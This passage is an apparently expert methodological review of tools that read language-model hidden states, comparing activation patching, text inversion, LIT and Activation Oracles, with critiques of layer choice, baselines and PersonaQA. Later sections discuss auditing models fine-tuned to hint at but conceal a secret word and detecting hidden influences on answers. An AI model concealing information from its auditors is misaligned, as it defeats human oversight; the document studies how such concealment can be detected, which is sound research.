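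Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the poor results at late insertion layers to traces of "x" in the earlier layers, but another cause seems at least as important. The placeholder is the last token of the query, so its vector accumulates information about "The largest city in" from the first layers on. Overwriting that vector at layer 25 of GPT-J deletes this information, and the model has three layers left to gather it again and find the answer.

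Their experiment on two-step questions, such as the one about the chief executive of the company behind Visual Basic Script, supports this explanation. For most source layers, insertion at layers 6 to 16 worked best. Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain that by the later layers, the model has already processed the question and copied a result to the last position, so the new subject is inserted too late. One could separate the two causes in the attribute test by counting only answers that begin with the first generated token, which contamination can't affect when the placeholder comes last. If late insertion still did badly, the lack of remaining layers would be the main problem.

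*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar gap for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, such as forming plurals, when added to its hidden states. For tasks where the logit lens eventually showed the answer, it first did so 10 to 25 layers after the layer where adding the vector worked best. For plurals in a base Llama model, adding the vector worked best at layer 8, and the logit lens first showed the answer at layer 24. A function vector represents a task rather than a subject, so these numbers don't apply to patching. But they show that the best layer for inserting information can be far from the layer where a tool can read the result.

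### The best source layer for inversion

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate Rep2Text adapter for each of six source layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using 16-token Wikipedia passages. The last three columns are GPT-4.1-mini's ratings.

| Source layer | ROUGE-1 | Structure | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
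| 20 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that structure is most prominent in early-to-middle layers and meaning in middle-to-late ones. The layers where the scores peak are weak evidence for this. The structure score is best at layer 10, but the topic score is equally good at layers 10, 15 and 20, and the entity score improves by only 0.01 between layers 10 and 15. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, is also highest at layer 10.

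The decline after the peak is clearer. From layer 10 to layer 30, structure falls by 0.13 and topic by only 0.03. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, structure falls by 0.11 over a similar range, while topic hardly changes. This suggests that late layers lose the form of the sentence but keep its subject.

Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern. All its scores are highest at layer 26 of 28, a depth where the other models are at or near their worst. The table shows ROUGE-1, with the layer in brackets.

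| Studied model | Earliest layer tested | Layer 10 | Best layer | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 (5) | 0.48 | 0.48 (10) | 0.40 (30) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 (5) | 0.52 | 0.55 (15) | 0.47 (30) |
| Gemma-7B | 0.45 (4) | 0.51 | 0.64 (26) | 0.64 (26) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 (4) | 0.45 | 0.46 (9) | 0.38 (26) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends on the model's architecture. Four models, two of them Llamas, are too few to show which feature of the architecture matters, but Gemma's results are enough to rule out a general rule that middle layers are best. For the two Llama models, the choice of layer within the first half of the network hardly matters. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily come from variation between training runs, since each adapter was apparently trained only once.

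Inverting a single vector from Llama-3.1-8B after layer 30 of 32 still gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.40 and the right topic most of the time. This supports the idea that late vectors keep much of their information about the text in a form that patching can't easily use. The support is only indirect, because the patching heatmaps come from GPT-J and concern facts that the text doesn't state.

The best layer may also depend on the task. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) introduces UAV, the question-answering reader that AVPO was compared with earlier, and tests it on layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B. Performance generally improved from the early to the middle layers and was strongest around the middle-to-late ones. That is somewhat later than for the Llama reconstructions, which might be because answering questions depends more on a text's subject than on its exact wording. But the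 two results also come from different models, so the task may not explain the difference.

### Layer 7 and layer 15

For the comparison with patching, Li and colleagues inverted only layers 7 and 15. They trained both a T5-Base and a Llama inverter on layer 7, but they report a single row of scores for one hidden state and don't say which inverter produced it. All scores are percentages, and the answering model is the ordinary Llama.

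| Category | Layer 7, inverter not named | Layer 15, T5-Base | Layer 15, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 25 | 44 | 23 |
| Dish to country | 7 | 25 | 22 |
| Athlete to position | 17 | 21 | 26 |
| Athlete to sport | 40 | 49 | 47 |
| Product to maker | 34 | 39 | 30 |
| Star to constellation | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If the layer 7 scores come from T5-Base, layer 15 is better in every category, by up to 19 points. If they come from the Llama inverter, layer 7 is slightly better on currencies and products and worse on the rest. The only clear result that holds for either inverter is that layer 7 does worse on dishes, a category with just 36 items.

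Comparing two layers isn't enough to support Li and colleagues' suggestion that information about the input may peak at layer 15, because the scores might be higher still at layer 11 or layer 20. In Rep2Text's sweep of the base version of the same model, layers 10 and 15 scored almost the same. Even layer 5 scored only 0.02 lower on ROUGE-1, though it scored 0.06 lower on entities, which matter more for answering these questions. The T5-Base inverter had also not finished training at layer 15, so a gap between layers could partly reflect differences in training progress.

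With the states of all tokens, scores at layers 7 and 15 were within two percentage points of each other in all six categories, probably because most tokens remain readable near their own positions at both layers. The choice of layer should matter more when only the last token's vector is available.

Li and colleagues report two patching scores for athletes' sports, 73% and 16%. The two scores use different source layers and different numbers of attempts, so here too we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each. The any-layer score for source layer 15 alone would help separate the two effects, but it is missing. They do report that including all 32 source layers lowered the average in early experiments, which agrees with the GPT-J heatmaps.

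### Averaging, choosing or fixing the layer

Two methods can change places depending on how a researcher summarises the layers. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Source layer | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 42 | 36 |
| 15 | 40 | 52 |
| 20 | 38 | 32 |
| Average | 40 | 35 |
| Best layer | 42 | 52 |

Method A scores 5 points higher than method B when averaged across layers, but B scores 10 points higher when each method uses its best layer. When both use the same layer, A scores higher at layer 10 and B scores higher at layer 15. If A's average is compared with B's score at a single layer, B is 12 points ahead at layer 15 and 4 points behind at layer 10. Li and colleagues' main comparison does this with patching and inversion.

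In the Rep2Text results, the ranking of models also depends on the layer. At layer 10, Mistral-7B is slightly easier to invert than Gemma-7B, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.52 compared with 0.51. Gemma's score is about 0.02 higher when averaged over six similar depths, and 0.09 higher when each model is measured at its best layer.

These summaries are all valid, but they measure different things. An average over layers estimates how well a method works for someone who doesn't know which layer to use. The score at the best layer shows how well the method can work after tuning the choice of layer. To find out which method recovers more from a given vector, we have to test both on the same vectors, either at one fixed layer or layer by layer.

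To compare patching with the probe, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a paired t-test that treats the accuracy at each source layer as one observation. Neighbouring layers have very similar vectors, because each layer only adds to the previous layer's vector. GPT-J's 28 layers therefore provide far fewer than 28 independent observations, and the p-values are probably too small. The large differences, such as 59 points on dishes, would likely still be significant in a better test, but a test across layers doesn't show whether a result would hold for other dishes.

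### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should read the same vectors, from the same texts, token positions and source layers, so the researcher has to train an inverter for every source layer in the comparison. If the researcher reports only one layer for each method, they should choose it using data separate from the test set. For patching, they should also choose the insertion layer on that separate data, then make only one attempt at each test item.

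Choosing the layer with the test items favours layers that scored well by chance, so the chosen layer's accuracy is overestimated on average. Suppose 15 layers all have a true accuracy of 25% on dishes. With 36 items, the standard error is about 7 points, so if the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 12 points too high on average. For the 1,344 items on athletes' positions, it would score about 2 points too high. In practice, the errors are correlated because every layer is tested on the same items, so the bias is smaller, but it's still a problem for the small categories. Patching benefits more from this bias because it can choose among hundreds of pairs of layers.

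The separate data should also contain different subjects, not just different sentences. The currency test uses several passages for the same country, and a layer that works well for Japan in one passage will probably work well for Japan in another.

Li and colleagues didn't test more layers mainly because of the compute required. Each single-state inverter takes about 190 GPU-hours, so covering all 15 source layers would take nearly 2,900, almost as much as their estimate for the entire project. A Rep2Text adapter takes about 14 GPU-hours, so adapters for layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 would together take fewer than the patching tests they already ran.

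## Does a correct readout show what the model knows, or only what it read?

Even a fair comparison on the same vectors would measure how often each method gives the right answer without showing where the answer comes from. When a verbalizer outputs "dollar" for the vector at "States", the studied model may have retrieved the currency, or the verbalizer may have identified the country and supplied the currency itself.

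Inversion followed by question answering always works like this, because the answering model gets only a reconstructed text and no hidden state. Its success on currencies shows that some questions in the test can be answered by recovering the text and using general knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore ask whether readouts convey privileged information, which is information available from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Researchers learn nothing new about the studied model from a readout that only repeats the input or adds what the verbalizer knows about it.

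### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues checked whether the usual test can be passed without hidden states by giving the verbalizer the source text and the reading prompt as ordinary words. They compared this text-only baseline with Patchscopes, again with up to 32 attempts, and with LIT, LatentQA's training method, which gets the states of all tokens but only one attempt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both the studied model and the verbalizer. The scores are percentages, and those for Patchscopes and LIT are averaged over source layers 1 to 15.

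| Category | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 82 | 79 | 31 |
| Dish to country | 58 | 45 | 21 |
| Athlete to position | 59 | 66 | 41 |
| Athlete to sport | 76 | 84 | 73 |
| Product to maker | 67 | 67 | 32 |
| Star to constellation | 43 | 41 | 28 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 38 |

With Ministral in both roles, the averages were 68% from the text, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

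A model with no access to hidden states does as well as the better of the two readout methods, so a high score on this test can't be evidence of privileged information. The facts it tests aren't privileged, since anyone can ask Llama what currency the United States uses. The test can show whether the hidden states retain information about the input.

We can learn much less about the methods from this result. The studied model and the verbalizer are both Llama here, and Llama knows the constellations of some stars but not others. A method that read this knowledge perfectly would score about as high as Llama does from the text, and so would a method that recovered the text and answered from it. A tie is therefore consistent with either kind of method, although Li and colleagues write that one would expect LIT and Patchscopes to beat the baseline if they used privileged knowledge.

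LIT did beat the baseline on athletes' positions and sports, and Li and colleagues find both differences significant. LIT's training on short answers may have helped, since the ordinary Llama's answers can run past the 20-token limit. But a Llama fine-tuned on the same questions, with text in place of hidden states, got only 39% of sports right from nearly exact reconstructions, so the reason for LIT's lead is unclear. Patchscopes' low scores don't favour either explanation, because the baseline reads the whole text, while Patchscopes reads a single vector that often loses the name of the athlete or star.

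### Invented people

A better test needs a studied model that knows something the verbalizer doesn't. Li and colleagues built such a test, PersonaQA, around 72 invented people with six attributes each. They had other language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and fine-tuned a base Llama-3.1-8B on these texts. They then ran the fine-tuned model on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and read the hidden states with prompts such as "The country of origin for x".

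In the original version, the attributes fit the names. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, and his favourite sport is cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled redistributes the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, everything is made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. The verbalizers had seen none of these texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

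| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 36 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 17 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 40 | 42 |
| Original | LIT | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| Shuffled | LIT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
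| Fantasy | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT's lead over the text-only baseline on the original version is misleading. LIT gets twice as many countries right, and with Ministral it scores 100% to the baseline's 3%. But the baseline is too low, because the ordinary models often refused to answer or used up their 20 tokens on chat. Shuffling the attributes also cuts LIT's score for countries to 3% with Llama and 1% with Ministral.

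Li and colleagues also compared the readouts from the shuffled model with the original attributes, and LIT got 94% of the countries right. So when the studied model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, LIT still usually gave Pakistan, the country that fits his name. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer relies on its own knowledge of the world. That's likely, but the studied model also started as Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuning may not have erased its association between the name and Pakistan. The verbalizer could have read that association from the hidden states. Either way, the readout missed what the studied model had most recently learned.

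In the fantasy version, the names give no clue to the answers, and every score is zero. Yet the studied model knew many of the answers. When Li and colleagues had it complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it got between 50% and 92% of the answer tokens right, depending on the attribute, while an untrained Llama got none.

This is strong evidence that neither method can report facts of this kind, but it doesn't show why. The hidden states after "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not contain his country, because nothing in the sentence requires it. Or they may contain it in a form that the verbalizer can't turn into "Veloria", a word absent from its training data.

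A verbalizer can fail in this way. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what an Activation Oracle can put into words. It reports that after some kinds of fine-tuning, an oracle could no longer name a particular concept, although a linear function could still detect the concept inside the oracle. The oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer.

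### When only the verbalizer knows the facts

Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the fantasy world too. They used 200 fictional people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They trained the studied model on all 200 people and the verbalizer on 160, keeping the other 40 as the test set. They also trained a linear probe on the studied model's layer 15 states for the same 160 people. In a further experiment, they replaced the studied model with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the fantasy world.

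| Attribute | Probe | LIT, studied model knows | LIT, studied model doesn't | Patchscopes, studied model knows | Patchscopes, studied model doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 18 | 20 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Food | 38 | 25 | 45 | 35 | 38 |
| Drink | 30 | 33 | 28 | 33 | 34 |
| Music | 20 | 23 | 23 | 47 | 42 |
| Sport | 25 | 15 | 26 | 34 | 35 |
| Board game | 20 | 28 | 28 | 43 | 50 |
| Average | 25 | 24 | 27 | 35 | 37 |

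The averages are slightly higher when the studied model has no knowledge, so a correct readout in this set-up is not evidence that the model has learned the fact.

Li and colleagues take the scores with the ordinary Llama as a sign that the verbalizer states its own knowledge, but guessing seems at least as likely. A verbalizer that has learned the ten possible answers gets 10% right by picking one at random, and more if some answers are more common than others. After training on the fantasy texts, the verbalizer could complete 97% of the answer tokens for sports but only 14% for countries. If it had recognised the names and answered from memory, it should have scored far higher on sports than on countries, but LIT scored 26% on sports and 12% on countries.

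The probe doesn't settle whether the studied model's states contain the attributes. Its average accuracy of 25% may be above chance, but to tell, we would need to know how often guessing the most common answer would be right. With 40 people in the test set, the standard error for a single attribute is about 7 percentage points.

Patchscopes probably scores higher than LIT because it gets 32 attempts, as in the earlier test without hidden states. For example, if its outputs for each person name three of twelve equally common sports, they will include the right one for about a quarter of the people by chance. This would also explain its lead over LIT on sports and board games in PersonaQA-Shuffled.

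One experiment by Li and colleagues is more favorable to patching. The source text listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is", and the verbalizer had to produce the name. The studied model had learned the shuffled attributes, but the verbalizer had learned only the original ones. Patchscopes produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases at the last layers tested. It never did so when both models had learned only the original attributes.

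The name wasn't in the input, and the verbalizer couldn't have inferred it, so the information must have come from the studied model. But the verbalizer never produced a full name. Li and colleagues point out that the first name was the studied model's next token, which the logit lens could have shown just as well. The verbalizer had also learned these names in its own training, unlike "Veloria", so the result doesn't show that patching can convey unfamiliar words.

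### The text-inversion objection

Activation Oracles are especially likely to answer from recovered text. In about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples, the task is to produce words just before or after the position of a hidden state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) argues that an oracle can therefore answer many questions by paraphrasing the nearby text, which the paper calls text inversion. Suppose a model has been writing about modular arithmetic and is about to change its approach. If the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected the uncertainty or only the topic. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) also gives text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

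Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks in which nearby text can't help, and the oracles scored at or barely above chance on all of them. For one task, they gave a model 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version missing a necessary quantity. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's answers to both versions, so that the same tokens had hidden states from different contexts. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the longer write-up, reports that the oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing quantity. This suggests that the oracle relied on the words, although the evidence would be stronger if a probe could tell the two sets of states apart.

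In another task, the oracle had to explain why a reasoning model was about to change course. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. Jakkli and colleagues then removed the cases that a language model could solve using only the preceding text, which left about 5%.

The oracles did better at detecting a change to the hidden states. The researchers added a vector for the concept of a pirate, at a strength that left the generated text almost unchanged. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the text did not. Text inversion can't easily explain this result, though the test covered only one concept.

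Several controls can help tell these explanations apart. One is a text-only baseline, in which a researcher checks whether a reader could have answered from the text without the hidden states. This reader has to be capable and have enough room to answer, or the baseline will be too low, as it was for PersonaQA. If the baseline does as well as the readout, the researcher can't tell from this test whether the verbalizer read the answer from the vector.

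Removing the hidden state shows what the verbalizer can answer without it. Jakkli and colleagues tried this with questions about topics that Chinese models censor, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. Their verbalizer gave more of the censored information without the hidden states than with them. It had started as a copy of the censored model, and its fine-tuning apparently weakened the censorship, so its answers didn't show what information the studied model was withholding.

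A researcher can also shuffle the states, giving the verbalizer a different item's vector while keeping the question and expected answer the same. If accuracy doesn't change, it doesn't depend on the vector. If accuracy falls, the verbalizer is using the vector, but possibly only to recover the text. For example, if the expected answer is "dollar" and the swapped vector comes from a sentence about Japan, the verbalizer could answer "yen" because the vector encodes the currency, or because the verbalizer recovers "Japan" from the vector and supplies the currency itself.

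A test that rules out text inversion has to keep the text the same while changing what the studied model knows. If the same verbalizer then gives different answers for different models, and each answer matches what that model has learned, the difference must come from the models. PersonaQA could provide such a test, and so can models that keep different secrets.

### Models with a secret word

Some evidence suggests that trained verbalizers can pass this kind of test. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that oracles can recover facts, including biographical ones, that a model learned in fine-tuning and that don't appear in the input text. The most direct test uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it.

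*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such models. Each of four base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, had one version that concealed "moon", one that concealed "ship" and one that concealed "snow". The paper read them with natural language autoencoders, which are trained to describe a hidden state so that a second model can rebuild it from the description. Although these autoencoders were trained only on the base models, their descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

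That figure alone doesn't rule out text inversion. The positions include the model's own replies, and a reply that hints at something in the night sky would let many readers guess "moon". The user's message and the chat template, which marks where each turn begins, are a better test because they contained none of the words and were the same for all three versions of a base model. At these positions, the descriptions named the right word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. The verbalizer was also the same for all three versions, so the difference in the descriptions must come from the studied models.

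This is much better evidence than a correct currency. Two differences may explain why it seems to conflict with the zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy. First, "moon" is an ordinary word that the verbalizer can already produce, unlike "Veloria". Second, each of these models learned a single secret that matters in every conversation, whereas the PersonaQA model learned hundreds of facts that each matter only for one name. A secret word could therefore affect almost every hidden state and be unusually easy to find.

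It's also unclear whether the descriptions show that the model is keeping a secret or only that fine-tuning has made it more likely to think of the moon. The word may not be privileged information in Li and colleagues' strict sense, because someone could probably guess it by asking the model for enough hints.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* removes more of the text's influence by subtracting the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's:

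$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\text{original}}).$$

Both models process the same text $x$, and $p$ is the token position. Subtracting one state from the other removes whatever they have in common, including much of the information about the input. The experiment covered 20 secret words for each of the same four base models. Descriptions of the differences recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models.

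The most informative positions came before the user's message, in text that contains only the template and a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. This text is the same for all twenty words, so no reader could infer the word from it. The word is also present before the user asks about it, which fits the idea that fine-tuning added it to nearly every hidden state.

The subtraction requires access to the original model and works less well for more diffuse changes. On models that had become broadly harmful after training on narrow material, such as bad medical advice, it did better than a baseline without access to hidden states but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

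### Attributes the model doesn't report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but can't state when asked, without fine-tuning the model to hide anything. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. A model can use these attributes to predict the next word, but its training as an assistant probably doesn't teach it to report them.

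They asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 different phrasings. Qwen read either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight hidden states from random positions in the text. For almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

Here, the input text contains the answer. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was from either source. The attributes are latent for Qwen in the sense that Qwen fails to report them, but a stronger model can infer them from the text. An auditor with access to Opus 4.8 would get more accurate answers by giving it the text than by using Qwen.

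A few vectors can't preserve a whole document, so if they support a better answer than the document does, Qwen has probably computed part of that answer by layer 24. But the verbalizer may have contributed too. It was first trained to imitate Claude's descriptions of texts, so it may have learned to describe style and period when the ordinary Qwen wouldn't. It could then recover some phrases from the vector and infer the period from them. To test this, one could train a copy of Qwen on the same descriptions, with the text as input instead of the hidden states. If its descriptions helped just as much, the gain would come from the training.

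Another of their tests concerns the model's behaviour, which the text doesn't state. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description of one hidden state whether the mark had influenced the answer. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also run the question without the misleading mark. Even here, someone reading only the text could partly guess from the question's difficulty, since Qwen might have got a hard question wrong without the mark.

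Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read hidden states, including natural language autoencoders, did no better at this than a baseline that saw only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better verbalizer wouldn't help, and the researcher would have to run the model on the edited prompt to find out.
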